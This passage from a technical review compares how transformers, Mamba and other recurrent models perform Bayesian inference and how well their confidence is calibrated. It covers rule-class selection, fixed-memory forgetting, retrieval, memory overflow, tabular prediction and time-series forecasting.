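Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern in the table by dividing Bayesian computation into three abilities. *Belief accumulation* combines evidence about something fixed, such as the outputs that a bijection has already used. *Belief transport* updates a belief to account for changes in the thing itself, as when the probability of state A fell from 80% to 74% before the new symbol arrived. *Retrieval*, which they call random-access binding, uses a cue to find a stored item by its content. In their account, transformers have all three abilities, Mamba has accumulation and transport but is weak at retrieval, LSTMs have only accumulation, and MLPs have none.

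Mamba's final-layer activity on the hidden Markov task forms five clusters, one for each hidden state. A linear readout of that activity explains 40% of the variation in the exact entropy, compared with 0.4% for the LSTM. Mamba's fixed-size state can therefore preserve information about how uncertain the model should be, at least over these 20-step sequences.

The account is plausible, but the experiments only weakly support it. Each ability is tested with only one task, so a difference in performance could come from some other feature of that task. The hidden Markov task also seems to need retrieval, because the model must find the relevant probabilities in the header at every step. The LSTM failed at recall, so a failed header lookup might explain its large error on hidden Markov models. Using the same $T$ and $E$ in every sequence would remove the need for a header and test transport more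 directly.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the LSTM's failure to fixed gates, but an LSTM's gates depend on its current input and previous state, as they acknowledge elsewhere. They also call their explanation a theorem but support it with experiments, not a proof, and they limit their conclusions to what each architecture achieved under standard training. Mamba reached 97.8% on recall after 30 passes through the data, while the transformer reached 100% after 12. This suggests that Mamba learns more slowly, but it doesn't establish a limit on what Mamba can do.

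Aswadi and colleagues point out that different beliefs about the task can produce the same forecast. The entropy results are therefore better evidence of what Mamba and the transformer predict than of how they reason.

### Longer sequences

The length test covers only the transformer and the MLP. Agarwal and colleagues trained on 20 prediction positions and then tested the optimised transformer on longer hidden Markov sequences:

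| Model | 20 positions | 30 positions | 50 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.000075 bits | 0.0125 bits | 0.0288 bits |
| Transformer without attention in its top two layers | 0.0016 bits | 0.555 bits | 1.79 bits |

The full transformer's error grew almost 400-fold between 20 and 50 positions but remained small. The MLP's error was about 0.4 bits at both lengths. The transformer's error rose smoothly, with no jump at position 20, which Agarwal and colleagues take as evidence that the model learned a general updating rule. The smoothness is surprising because this transformer learns a separate embedding for each position, and embeddings for positions beyond the training length would normally get no training. In Liu and colleagues' regression experiments, unfamiliar position signals made uncertainty estimates much worse.

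The second row shows that low error at the training length doesn't guarantee good uncertainty on longer sequences. At the training length, the restricted transformer had a smaller error than Mamba did in the four-way comparison, but its error at 50 positions was 1.79 bits. We therefore can't predict Mamba's error on longer sequences from its 0.024 bits at the training length. The paper gives no Mamba result for 30 or 50 positions.

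### Choosing between classes of rules

In each task so far, all sequences followed the same kind of rule. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) tested transformers that also had to infer which kind of rule applied. In one experiment, half the sequences came from an arbitrary bijection of 16 numbers and half from a rotation, which adds a fixed number and wraps around at 16.

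The right confidence depends heavily on this choice. Suppose the first three pairs all fit the same rotation. If the mapping is a rotation, the first pair fixes the shift and the next two must match it. An arbitrary bijection would match those two with probability 1/15 × 1/14, so the odds are 210 to 1 for a rotation. The ideal forecast gives the rotation's answer a probability of 99.6%, with an entropy of 0.06 bits. A predictor based only on arbitrary bijections would give each of the 13 unused outputs about 8%, with an entropy of 3.7 bits.

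The table shows the entropy errors of transformers with 2.8 million parameters. An *involution* swaps elements in pairs, so if it sends 3 to 9, it also sends 9 to 3. A *three-cycle* rule sends elements around loops of three. In the last column, the meanings of the tokens change with every sequence.

| Classes to choose between | Tokens with fixed meanings (bits) | Tokens relabelled in every sequence (bits) |
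|---|---|---|
| Rotations or any bijection | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Involutions or any bijection | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Involutions or three-cycles | 0.077 | 0.076 |
| $ax + b \pmod{17}$ or any bijection | 1.11 | not reported |

The transformer could choose between classes when this required matching tokens or simple addition. It failed when it had to combine addition with a new set of labels, even though a header gave the order of the labels. A larger model with 316 million parameters still had an error of 1.17 bits. When the labels were arbitrary but stayed the same in every sequence, the error was 0.009 bits.

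The network was fairly clearly underconfident on relabelled rotations, spreading its probability over outputs when the evidence pointed to one. Its average error was 1.28 bits, and a predictor that ruled out used outputs but never considered rotations would average about 1.27 bits in this experiment. Dalal and colleagues also found that the network had learned to eliminate used outputs.

In two other experiments, neither of which included Mamba, transformers also learned to combine evidence about classes. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports that, on a mixture of task families, a transformer's error quickly approached that of a predictor given the correct family, although noisier tasks required more examples. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained four-layer transformers on three families of 64-symbol sources. After four tokens, the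 transformers' loss exceeded the ideal mixture's by about 0.005 bits in one training run and 0.003 in another.

Dalal and colleagues also gave the involution task to general-purpose language models and found much larger errors (0.60 bits for GPT-4o, for example). But the prompt stated only that the function was a bijection, while the reference answer assumed a 50% chance of an involution. The answers of a model that followed the prompt literally would differ from the reference without being badly calibrated. The estimates also came from the five most likely tokens or from 20 samples per question, which adds measurement error.

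### When the true class is missing

In the experiments by Dalal and colleagues, the true rule always belonged to one of the two training classes. In their closest test of a missing class, they relabelled the tokens for a network trained on rotations with fixed number tokens, and its error rose from 0.008 to 1.42 bits. But a relabelled rotation is still a bijection, so the broader training class still covered it. When a pair contradicts an apparent rotation, the ideal predictor falls back on the broader class and again treats all unused outputs as equally likely. The trained network's entropy likewise rose in a single step.

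Without a broader class, the ideal predictor can assign all its probability to a wrong answer. Suppose its only classes are involutions and three-cycles, and the true rule sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 back to 1. The first two pairs rule out an involution, and a three-cycle would send 3 to 1, so the predictor gives 1 a probability of 100%. The correct answer, 4, has a probability of zero and therefore an infinite log loss. Conditioning on that answer leaves both classes with zero probability, so Bayes' rule no longer gives a forecast. The behavior of a trained transformer or Mamba at that point depends on how it extrapolates.

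Feder and Urbanke tested a transformer on a class of sources that was missing from training. Each of their 64 tokens stood for a pair of symbols, and the two symbols followed separate Markov chains with eight states each. After training, they shuffled which token stood for which pair and kept the new assignment for the whole sequence. Under the old assignment, the two symbols in each pair no longer behaved independently, so no source in the training family fitted the data.

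The ideal predictor for the training family can only fit two separate chains. Even with unlimited context, the predictor's extra loss compared with one that knows the true probabilities approaches

$$h_1 + h_2 - h_{12}.$$

Here each token is read with the old assignment, $h_1$ is the average entropy of its first part given the first part of the previous token, and $h_2$ is the same quantity for the second part. The average entropy of the whole token given the whole previous token is $h_{12}$. For chains with strongly concentrated transition probabilities, the predicted limit of the extra loss was 2.237 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, the extra loss was 2.299 bits for the ideal predictor and 2.309 for the transformer. As with the two-coin pool, more context from the new source therefore didn't remove the error.

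However, this error doesn't imply overconfidence on average. In the long run, the ideal predictor learns how often each part of the token follows its own previous value. Its average log loss and average predictive entropy then both equal the sum of the formula's first two terms, so its losses are as large as its uncertainty implies. It misses a pattern that would allow sharper forecasts. The two-coin predictor's expected loss on the 60% coin, by contrast, was about three times its entropy, because it can't adjust to the frequencies it observes.

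This argument applies to the ideal predictor, and Feder and Urbanke measured the transformer's loss rather than its entropy. Outside the training family, two predictors can make different forecasts and have the same average loss, so the transformer could still be overconfident on some tokens.

They also tested on sources that changed partway through, after training only on sources that stayed the same. When both chains got new transition probabilities after 256 tokens, the ideal predictor kept combining old and new evidence. By token 1,024, the change still raised the transformer's loss by 0.350 bits per token, close to the predicted 0.345. Old evidence can cause overconfidence after such a change. Suppose one state in a two-state chain has led to state 0 all 30 times so far, but now always leads to state 1. After ten of the new moves, Laplace smoothing would still give state 0 a probability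 of 31/42, or 74%. The transformer had access to every token, but nothing in its training rewarded it for discarding the old ones. Mamba learned to discard old counts in the experiment by Bondaschi and colleagues, where training included changes and a special symbol marked each one.

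## What a fixed-size memory loses, and whether confidence reflects the loss

A state-space model has a memory of fixed size, so on a long input it sometimes has to predict from less evidence than it has read. Losing evidence makes its predictions less accurate, but makes them overconfident only if the model's probabilities don't account for the loss. The studies discussed below mostly measure squared error or recall. Some measure log loss, and one uses predictive entropy to choose between passages of text, but none reports calibration.

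### Uniform and exponential weights

Arda and colleagues compare the two families on regression tasks in which the model makes a prediction after every example. They measure cumulative Bayes regret,

$$\text{Reg}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\bigl[(g_t - g_t^{\text{Bayes}})^2\bigr],$$

where $g_t$ is the model's prediction after $t$ examples and $g_t^{\text{Bayes}}$ is the ideal one. Poor early predictions count as much as poor late ones.

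In the simplest case, the task stays fixed and each answer appears beside its input. Here, one layer of linear attention, or one state-space layer with fixed dynamics, provably can weight an example only by its age. The best linear attention layer gives a weight of $1/L$ to each of the last $L$ examples and ignores the rest. The best state-space layer gives the example $u$ steps back a weight of $(1-\alpha)\alpha^u$, so older examples fade gradually.

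Suppose the task has a single input, the sequence has 128 steps, and the input, the unknown slope and the noise each have a variance of 1. The formulas then give a window of about 34 examples for attention and a decay $\alpha$ of about 0.95 for the state-space layer. Attention's regret is about 15% higher than the state-space layer's.

Discarding examples can help even when the task never changes, because these layers can't adjust their weights as the sequence grows. If attention gave each of the 128 examples a weight of 1/128, the total weight after ten examples would be 8%, and the estimated slope would be about 8% of its proper size. With a window of 34, the total after ten examples is 29%, and with exponential weights it is 40%. Extra layers or normalization remove this restriction in both families, so the result describes the core mechanisms rather than complete models.

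### What an exponential average is worth

The average of $n$ independent measurements with noise variance $\sigma^2$ has an error variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Unequal weights $w_u$ make the average less precise, as if it contained fewer measurements. This smaller number is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_u w_u\right)^2}{\sum_u w_u^2}.$$

For weights $\alpha^u$ on a long input, the effective number of observations is $(1+\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$. With a decay of $\alpha = 0.95$, that is 1.95/0.05 = 39, however long the input. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the read-out, which turns the state into a prediction, acted as if the state had kept every observation equally.

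| Observations read | Effective sample size | Factor by which the read-out understates the standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 1.04 |
| 50 | 33 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 39 | 1.6 |
| 400 | 39 | 3.2 |
| 1,600 | 39 | 6.4 |

After 400 observations, the true standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt{39}$, or $0.16\sigma$, but this read-out would give $\sigma/\sqrt{400}$, or $0.05\sigma$. Its 95% intervals would contain the true value of the unknown quantity only 46% of the time.

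Forgetting could make state-space models overconfident, but this has not been observed. It would also require a fairly specific mistake, in which the read-out bases its confidence on every observation the model has read, including those the state has lost. A state with a decay of 0.95 doesn't record whether the model has read 400 observations or 4,000, so the read-out would need a count from elsewhere, such as a part of the state that decays more slowly. Mamba-2 can hold such a count, since Arda and colleagues constructed starting weights that use one part of its state to add up observations and another to count them.

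In the opposite case, the read-out learns how much information the state has lost. It gives a standard error of $0.16\sigma$ after both 400 and 4,000 observations. The model is less certain than one that kept every observation, but it is calibrated. Training on log loss favors this outcome because the best prediction from a given state averages over all the training contexts that lead to that state.

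But that training signal can be very weak. If the model predicts the next noisy measurement instead of the underlying quantity, most of its uncertainty comes from measurement noise. Acting as if it had kept 400 observations would increase its loss by only about 0.0001 nats per prediction, and its 95% intervals would still cover 94.7% of measurements. This overconfidence would matter more on unfamiliar inputs. In one-input regression, a query five times the typical size multiplies the uncertainty about the slope by five, and coverage would fall to about 89%.

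To test whether a state-space model's confidence reflects the information its fixed-size memory loses, researchers could train state-space and attention models with log loss to estimate a fixed quantity and report a standard deviation for the estimate. They could then lengthen the input. If the state-space model's actual error levels off while its reported standard deviation keeps falling, its confidence does not reflect the lost information. If both level off together, the read-out has learned to account for it.

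### The weights that trained models learn

Arda and colleagues have already done part of this test by training a one-layer transformer and a one-layer Mamba-2 to estimate a number from up to 128 noisy measurements. In one task the number stayed fixed, so the ideal estimate weighted all measurements equally. In the other the number drifted, so the ideal weight shrank by a factor of 0.9 with each step back in time. They then recovered each model's weights on the measurements by regressing its final estimates on them.

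| Task | Error in transformer's weights | Error in Mamba-2's weights | Transformer's relative squared error | Mamba-2's relative squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 6% | 49% | 0.0032 | 0.0061 |
| Drifting number | 68% | 13% | 0.080 | 0.019 |

The transformer learned flatter weights and Mamba-2 learned decaying ones, regardless of which the task required. This was a tendency of training rather than a hard limit, since starting each model with weighting closer to the other's cut Mamba-2's error on the fixed number by 60% and the transformer's error on the drifting number by about 70%.

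These figures also limit how much evidence Mamba-2 could have lost. If a model's weights differ from equal weights by 49%, its estimate still uses the equivalent of at least 97 of the 128 measurements. Counting all 128 would understate the standard error by at most 15%, far less than the factor of 3.2 in the example. The understatement could grow on longer inputs, but the experiment didn't test them. The models also reported only estimates, not uncertainty.

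Keeping old evidence can also cause overconfidence, as with the Markov chains that changed partway through. In the drifting task, the noise variance was 9 and the number's variance grew by 0.1 per step. If the number were fixed, a plain average of all 128 measurements would have a standard error of 0.27. Because the number drifts, the average's typical error is about 2.1, nearly eight times as large. A model trained only on fixed quantities could therefore be badly overconfident on a drifting one, and weighting all measurements equally would make this worse.

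### Finding an item by content

Averaging tolerates some memory loss because no single observation matters much. Retrieval is harder because the model must recover one particular item, which isn't specified until the query arrives. Arda and colleagues study a task with $R$ possible keys, where the current key determines which earlier input to use. They prove that softmax attention can solve it with a width that grows only as $\log R$. The selective state-space models they analyze need a state that grows at least as fast as $R/\log R$. Linear attention fails at any width if the number of layers is fixed, so the advantage comes from softmax and not just from storing tokens.

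The experiments used two-layer models that predicted whether a choice would produce a reward. Each reward arrived late, with a key that identified its choice. The score is based on log loss in excess of the ideal predictor's, scaled so that 1 matches the ideal predictor and 0 matches a constant 50% forecast. The table shows the smallest width per layer that reached a score of 0.8.

| Number of keys | Transformer | Mamba-2 |
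|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 64 |
| 16 | 10 | 256 |
| 32 | 12 | 1,024 |
| 64 | 12 | 4,096 |
| 128 | 24 | None up to 16,384 |

Mamba-2's required width quadrupled each time the number of keys doubled, which is faster growth than the theoretical minimum. Training may explain part of the difference. With 128 keys, widening the state from 8,192 to 16,384 lowered the score from 0.28 to 0.19, even though a wider model can represent everything a narrower one can. Width also differs from total memory. With 64 keys, the successful transformer stored 12,288 numbers for its 256 tokens, while Mamba-2's two states held 8,192.

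State-space models had a clearer memory advantage when rewards arrived after a fixed delay of 16 steps. Mamba-2 could match each reward to its choice once its convolution was long enough to span the delay. The smallest successful transformer needed 5.2 times as much storage, counting both parameters and memory.

The log loss scores also provide some evidence about confidence. A model that has lost the relevant item and forecasts 30% when the ideal forecast is 70% has about four times the excess loss of a 50% forecast, for a score of −3.1. Mamba-2 models whose convolution was too short to span the delay scored close to 0, as did one-layer transformers. Their failures therefore didn't produce large numbers of confident mistakes, which is consistent with the read-out learning what the state has lost. A score near 0 could still result from averaging some overconfident forecasts with some good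 ones. The test data also came from the same distribution as the training data, on which log loss had already penalized such mistakes.

### How the models retrieve

In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (2025), Arora, Rathi and colleagues trained two-layer models on associative recall with 32 key–value pairs. They replaced the relevant key with a wrong one, then restored the original internal activity at one position at a time to see where the right answer's probability recovered.

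The transformer had formed an induction head, attaching the key to the value in the first layer, so restoring activity at the value was enough. The same was true of Based, which combines short convolutions with linear attention. Mamba usually solved the task entirely in its first layer. Its short convolution carried information about each pair forward to the next key, and the state-space part then retrieved the answer. Without the convolution, Mamba failed to learn the task. On a second task, where related symbols weren't always adjacent, Mamba learned without convolution and used a two-layer mechanism like the transformer's.

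Arora and colleagues report the average probability of the right answer as well as accuracy. The largest Mamba gave the right answer an average probability of 90.3% and was right 91.25% of the time. The two figures look well matched, but they don't establish calibration. Consider two hypothetical models that are both right 91.25% of the time:

- One is certain and correct on 90% of queries and spreads its probability evenly over eight candidates on the rest. It is perfectly calibrated.
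- The other is certain on every query, including the 8.75% it gets wrong. Its signed gap is +8.75 points.

Both give the right answer an average probability of 91.25%. For the real Mamba, the published figures are consistent with a signed gap anywhere from about −1 to +8 points. Narrowing this range would require Mamba's confidence on the queries it got wrong.

Retrieval can fail for reasons other than a small state. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Achilles' Heel of Mamba*, gave models several orderings of three numbers, followed by one of those orderings reversed, and asked where the original had appeared. Transformers solved this easily, but Mamba struggled. Its convolution mixes neighboring tokens in an order-dependent way, so a sequence and its reversal already look different when they enter the state. Adding a path around the convolution, along with position information, improved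 Mamba's performance substantially.

Failures caused by poor training settings can also look like a memory limit. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, ran more than 3,000 experiments and found that Mamba succeeded only within a narrow range of learning rates, while transformers succeeded across a wide range. With a finer search over learning rates, Mamba solved recall tasks that earlier work had found too long for it. A comparison of confidence would need an equally careful search, because a badly trained Mamba could be overconfident for reasons unrelated to its memory.

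### Recurrent states outside their trained range

State-space language models can perform much worse on texts longer than those they were trained on. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, measured perplexity at each position in long texts. It rose sharply for Mamba and Mamba-2 models trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, and for gated linear attention, another recurrent design, trained on sequences of 512.

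Their explanation is that long inputs produce states that never occurred in training. Training normally starts from a state of zeros and stops after a fixed number of tokens, so the read-out is trained only on states from that early stretch. In a small Mamba-2, the spread of the state's values was almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at position 2,048. The spread would double over that range if the state added up independent inputs without decay, since it would grow with the square root of length. If the state were instead multiplied by 0.95 at each step, the spread would level off within about 100 steps. Slow decay therefore preserves more evidence but makes an unfamiliar state more likely on a long input.

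Large states alone aren't the problem, however, since a repaired model had larger states at almost every position and still handled long inputs well. More training on short sequences can also make a model worse at handling long inputs. One Mamba-2 model began to fail on them only after training on more than 7.5 times the amount of text recommended for its size under standard scaling rules.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested four repairs, each of which briefly continues training from a nonzero starting state. The table shows the results for Mamba-2 after 100 extra steps, about 0.02% of the original training.

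| Starting state | Effect on long inputs |
|---|---|
| Random noise | Slight improvement at 370 million parameters, failure at 780 million and 1.3 billion |
| Noise fitted to the mean and variance of real final states | Large improvement at 370 and 780 million parameters, failure at 1.3 billion |
| Final state from a different text | Success at every size, up to 32,000 tokens |
| Final state from the previous part of the same text | Success at every size, up to 32,000 tokens |

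The third repair works about as well as the fourth even though the starting state comes from unrelated text. This supports the explanation, because the model trains on realistic states without training on longer documents. With 500 training steps, the third repair extended the length over which perplexity stays good from 2,000 tokens to 128,000.

The repairs improved tasks that depend on distant text, which a model could ignore and still keep its perplexity low. After fine-tuning with fitted noise on sequences of only 2,048 tokens, a 780-million-parameter model could find a five-digit number in a text of 256,000 tokens with perfect accuracy.

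Rising perplexity doesn't show whether the model is spreading its probability too widely or making confident mistakes. Comparing log loss with predictive entropy would distinguish the two, since an average loss above the average entropy means overconfidence. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without the earliest part of the text, and found that the failing models depended far too much on those early tokens. They could have calculated entropy from the same probabilities, but they don't report it.

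### Memory overflow and entropy

A state can also fail on an input well within the training length if the input contains too many separate facts. Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues call this *memory overflow* in *Overflow Prevention Enhances Long-Context Recurrent LLMs* (2025). They gave Falcon-Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter language model, between 15 and 160 key–value pairs and padded every input to 1,200 tokens, so that only the number of facts changed. Recall was slightly above 80% with few facts and fell steeply as they added more.

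Each of the model's layers has 4,096 channels with 16 state values each, or 65,536 numbers, which seems ample for 160 pairs. The limit therefore depends on how well the model writes and reads its state, as well as on the state's size. Small two-layer Mamba models trained to recall 128 facts also overflowed. Larger states helped but didn't eliminate the problem.

To avoid overflow, Ben-Kish and colleagues split a long text into chunks, run the model on each chunk separately, and answer from the chunk that gives the lowest entropy for the first token of the answer. Their comparison of selection methods on HotPotQA, a question-answering benchmark, indirectly tests whether entropy reflects what the state contains.

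| Method | Up to 4,000 tokens | 4,000–8,000 tokens | Over 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 36.4 | 21.2 | 18.4 |
| Random chunk | 35.5 | 23.0 | 27.6 |
| Chunk with lowest entropy | 39.7 | 37.1 | 35.2 |

On the longest texts, Falcon-Mamba answered better from a random chunk than from the whole text. Choosing the chunk by entropy improved the answers further, so the model tends to be more confident when its state holds useful information. This is some evidence that a recurrent model's confidence is related to what it has lost.

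But selecting a chunk by entropy requires only that the chunks be ranked correctly. If every chunk's entropy were half what it should be, the same chunk would be selected and every answer would be overconfident. Low entropy can also mean that the model is confident the chunk contains no answer, so Ben-Kish and colleagues told models to return "Error" for such chunks and discarded them. On the longest documents in a wider set of question-answering tasks, this raised Falcon-Mamba's score from 27.0 to 36.3 but lowered the newer Falcon3-Mamba's from 35.6 to 30.1. The experiment also doesn't test overconfidence directly, which would require comparing the model's entropy on a whole overflowing text with its error rate there.

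### How transformers fail on long inputs

Transformers can also fail on inputs longer than those in training. In *Retrievit*, Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues (2026) trained models with about 150 million parameters to find a pair of tokens in a sequence and copy the three tokens after it. Training sequences had at most 100 tokens, and test sequences had up to 1,000.

Transformers with rotary position encoding, the standard method, generalized poorly to longer sequences. Without position encoding, they did about as well as Mamba-2 but needed much more training data than with rotary encoding. Mamba-2 improved when the query came first, because it could then ignore irrelevant tokens as it read. Hybrid models were nearly perfect on sequences up to about ten times the training length. These results measure accuracy, but Liu and colleagues also traced poor uncertainty estimates on long prompts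 mainly to unfamiliar position signals.

Large transformers also have trouble with long documents. Ben-Kish and colleagues compared language models on LongBench v2, a set of four-option questions about long texts, where random guessing scores 25% on average. The Mamba model in the table used their chunking method, so its state never had to hold a whole document.

| Model | Up to 32,000 words | 32,000–128,000 words | Over 128,000 words |
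|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (transformer) | 35.0% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (transformer) | 36.1% | 23.7% | 18.5% |
| Falcon3-Mamba 7B with chunking | 29.4% | 32.6% | 29.6% |

On the longest texts, Qwen was right 18.5% of the time. The most likely of four options always has a probability of at least 25%, so +6.5 points is a rough minimum for Qwen's signed gap if it always picked that option. The minimum would be smaller if some of its answers were invalid and counted as wrong.

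## Tables and time series: Mamba models that output a distribution

Two applied studies from 2025 use Mamba in systems meant to estimate the uncertainty of their own predictions, but neither can show whether Mamba or transformers are more overconfident. The first compares Mamba with a transformer at predicting labels in tables, but it measures accuracy, not calibration. The second forecasts time series and checks how often the true value falls inside the predicted range, but it doesn't include a transformer.

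### Mamba inside TabPFN

TabPFN is a prior-data fitted network for tables. In *TabPFN*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022) trained a 12-layer transformer on about 9 million synthetic tables, each generated by a randomly drawn causal model or neural network. They trained it to minimise log loss when predicting the labels of some rows from the other, labelled rows. Given a real table, it outputs class probabilities without further training. Every real table is therefore an unseen task, and it comes from a different distribution than the synthetic ones. Even perfect training would guarantee calibration only on the synthetic tables.

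*State-Space Models for Tabular Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Koch, Wever et al., 2025) compares a transformer-based network with versions that use Mamba or Hydra, a state-space model that reads the rows in both directions. The comparison uses 30 tables from OpenML-CC18, a public benchmark, with 16 random splits per table. The tables cover subjects such as credit applications, diabetes and protein levels in mice, and have at most 2,000 rows, 100 features and 10 classes. The figures below are averages of the published results. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of another.

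| Measure | Transformer | Mamba | Hydra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all 30 tables | 82.0% | 75.9% | 79.5% |
| Accuracy, 17 tables with two classes | 84.9% | 83.2% | 84.1% |
| Accuracy, 13 tables with more classes | 78.2% | 66.3% | 73.5% |
| AUC, all 30 tables | 0.888 | 0.855 | 0.877 |

Mamba trails the transformer mainly on tables with many classes. On the mouse protein table, which has eight classes, its accuracy was 75.3%, compared with 99.5% for the transformer. On two-class tables, most of the gap comes from a single table of tic-tac-toe positions, and without it the gap is 0.4 points.

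Training probably explains some of these differences. Hydra trained for 134 hours, Mamba for 52 and the transformer for 48, and the researchers couldn't do a thorough search over training settings. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (Schnurr, Sarnthein et al., 2026) reports a more controlled comparison, in which every model had 12.5 million parameters and trained on the same kind of synthetic tables. On reduced versions of the OpenML tables, Mamba-2 was 79.5% accurate and softmax attention 81.7%, a gap of about 2 points instead of 6.

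Koch and colleagues report no expected calibration error or log loss, and accuracy and AUC can't replace them. Squaring the odds of every forecast in a two-class problem turns 80% into 94% and 20% into 6%. This makes the forecasts far more confident but keeps every ranking and predicted class the same, so accuracy and AUC don't change.

### Why the order of rows matters

The rows of a table usually have no meaningful order. Row order does not affect the posterior predictive, because the weight of each possible task depends on the product of the probabilities it gives to the individual rows. The same invariance is built into TabPFN's transformer, because the labelled rows all attend to each other and carry no position information.

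Mamba reads the rows one at a time, so their order matters. Earlier rows can fade from the state before the query arrives, and the model processes the first row without information from the later ones. Suppose eight rows have identical features, four with the label "yes" and four with "no". The natural forecast for a ninth such row is 50%. A model that gives each row 0.8 times the weight of the row after it would assign "yes" a probability of 71% if the "yes" rows came last, and 29% if they came first.

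Hydra reduces this problem by reading in both directions, but its predictions still depend on the order. Koch and colleagues therefore also shuffle the labelled rows $r$ times and average the predicted probabilities:

$$\bar q(y) = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} q(y \mid x, D_i),$$

where $D_i$ is the table in its $i$-th random order. In the eight-row example, averaging the two extreme orders gives 50%. The method takes $r$ times as long as a single prediction. With more shuffles, the KL divergence between predictions from differently ordered tables fell and accuracy rose slightly, while AUC did not improve significantly.

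Averaging also lowers mean confidence or leaves it unchanged, because the highest probability in an averaged forecast can't exceed the average of the highest probabilities in the separate forecasts. Since accuracy rose slightly, the signed confidence gap must have fallen. That would improve calibration if Mamba and Hydra were overconfident on these tables and worsen it if they were underconfident, but the published scores don't show which they were.

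Sensitivity to row order may not be the main reason for Mamba's lower accuracy. Schnurr and colleagues also tested DeltaNet, a recurrent model that erases the value stored in its state under a key before writing a new one. DeltaNet reads rows in order, yet it had a higher AUC on both benchmarks than a version of linear attention that ignores order. How a model updates its state therefore seems to matter more than whether it ignores row order.

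Bidirectional reading didn't solve the problem of long tables either. All the recurrent models got worse beyond two to four times the training length. Schnurr and colleagues found that a state of the same size could have held a good solution, and traced the failure to drifting states in the deeper layers. Starting training from the final state of another sequence repaired Mamba-2 on long texts but did not solve the problem on tables.

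### Disagreement between shuffles as a warning sign

A user could also treat the variation between shuffles as a sign that a forecast is unreliable. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the model gives to one class under order $i$, and let $q^*$ be the ideal probability, which is the same for every order. Then

$$\frac{1}{r}\sum_i (q_i - q^*)^2 = (\bar q - q^*)^2 + \frac{1}{r}\sum_i (q_i - \bar q)^2.$$

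The left side is the average squared error of a forecast from a single order. The last term is the variance between shuffles, which anyone can calculate without knowing the right answer or the ideal forecast. The error can't be smaller than this variance. Suppose half the shuffles give a class 95% and the other half give it 55%, so a user who runs the model once might see only the 95%. The variance is 0.2², so a forecast from a single order is typically at least 20 points from the ideal.

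Agreement between shuffles is much weaker evidence. Shuffling the flips never changes the two-coin predictor's forecast, however wrong that forecast is for a new coin. TabPFN's transformer would also pass the test on every table. The test can detect only errors caused by order sensitivity, and it is unknown how often these accompany overconfidence on unfamiliar tables. Koch and colleagues could have checked this with their existing predictions by comparing confidence with accuracy separately for queries with high and low disagreement.

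A model can also avoid most of the order sensitivity by design. *SOMTab* (Wang, Zhang and Ma, 2026) uses attention to collect the entries of a table into a fixed set of slots, which stay the same however the rows are shuffled. Mamba-2 then processes the slots, and a final attention stage compares each query with the labelled rows. The hybrid's log loss came close to that of strong transformers on a collection of classification tables, but log loss doesn't isolate calibration. Predictions would also no longer change much when the rows are shuffled, so such changes couldn't serve as a warning.

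### Mamba forecasts with a predicted variance

A time-series forecast needs a range as well as a central value. Pessoa, Campitelli and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba time series forecasting with uncertainty propagation*, built a system called Mamba-ProbTSF from two networks that both read the past of a series. S-Mamba, a Mamba model for forecasting, predicts the mean $\mu_\tau$ for each future step $\tau$, and an ordinary fully connected network predicts the standard deviation $\sigma_\tau$. The mean network first trains alone on squared error. Then both train together on the normal-distribution log loss that Liu and colleagues used for regression, summed over the future steps. To check the predicted ranges, the researchers divide each error by the predicted standard deviation:

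$$z_\tau = \frac{x_\tau - \mu_\tau}{\sigma_\tau}.$$

Here $x_\tau$ is the observed value. If the forecasts are right, $z_\tau$ has a variance of 1 on test data. A larger variance means the predicted ranges are too narrow overall.

The first two tests used artificial series with added noise, one made of sine waves and the other generated by a nonlinear oscillator equation. In both, the variance of $z_\tau$ stayed close to 1, including when S-Mamba also predicted the standard deviation. Each sine series had its own frequency, which the model had to infer from the past, so this is some evidence that Mamba can be well calibrated on unseen tasks of a familiar type. However, it was a fairly easy test of confidence because the noise always had a standard deviation of 1, so a network that always predicted 1 would have done well once its mean was accurate.

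The real data were hourly electricity use by 321 customers and hourly road occupancy in the San Francisco Bay Area. The table shows how often the true value fell within the predicted range.

| Range around the forecast | Expected | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 68.3% | 73% | 84% |
| 2 standard deviations | 95.4% | 93% | 96% |
| 3 standard deviations | 99.7% | 98% | not reported |

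For electricity, the estimates that Pessoa and colleagues call conservative are conservative only for the narrowest range. About 2% of the values fell outside three standard deviations, roughly seven times as many as expected. The system was underconfident about ordinary hours and overconfident about extreme ones. For traffic, the variance of $z_\tau$ sometimes became very large, which the researchers attribute to rare congestion.

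This pattern can arise without a fault in Mamba. The loss pushes $\sigma_\tau^2$ towards the mean squared error, which a few large errors can raise greatly. Suppose 90% of errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 times the predicted one and the other 10% have slightly more than twice the predicted one. The predicted variance is then right on average, but the three ranges cover 75%, 96% and 98.5% of values. A transformer trained with the same loss on the same data would probably show a similar pattern. Conformal intervals could correct the coverage only if future errors resembled those on recent data.

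The loss also treats the errors at different hours as independent once the past is known. A grid operator who wanted a daily total would have to add 24 hourly forecasts. If each pair of hourly errors had a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the total would be about 3.5 times as large as independence implies. The daily forecast could therefore be badly overconfident even if every hourly range had perfect coverage.

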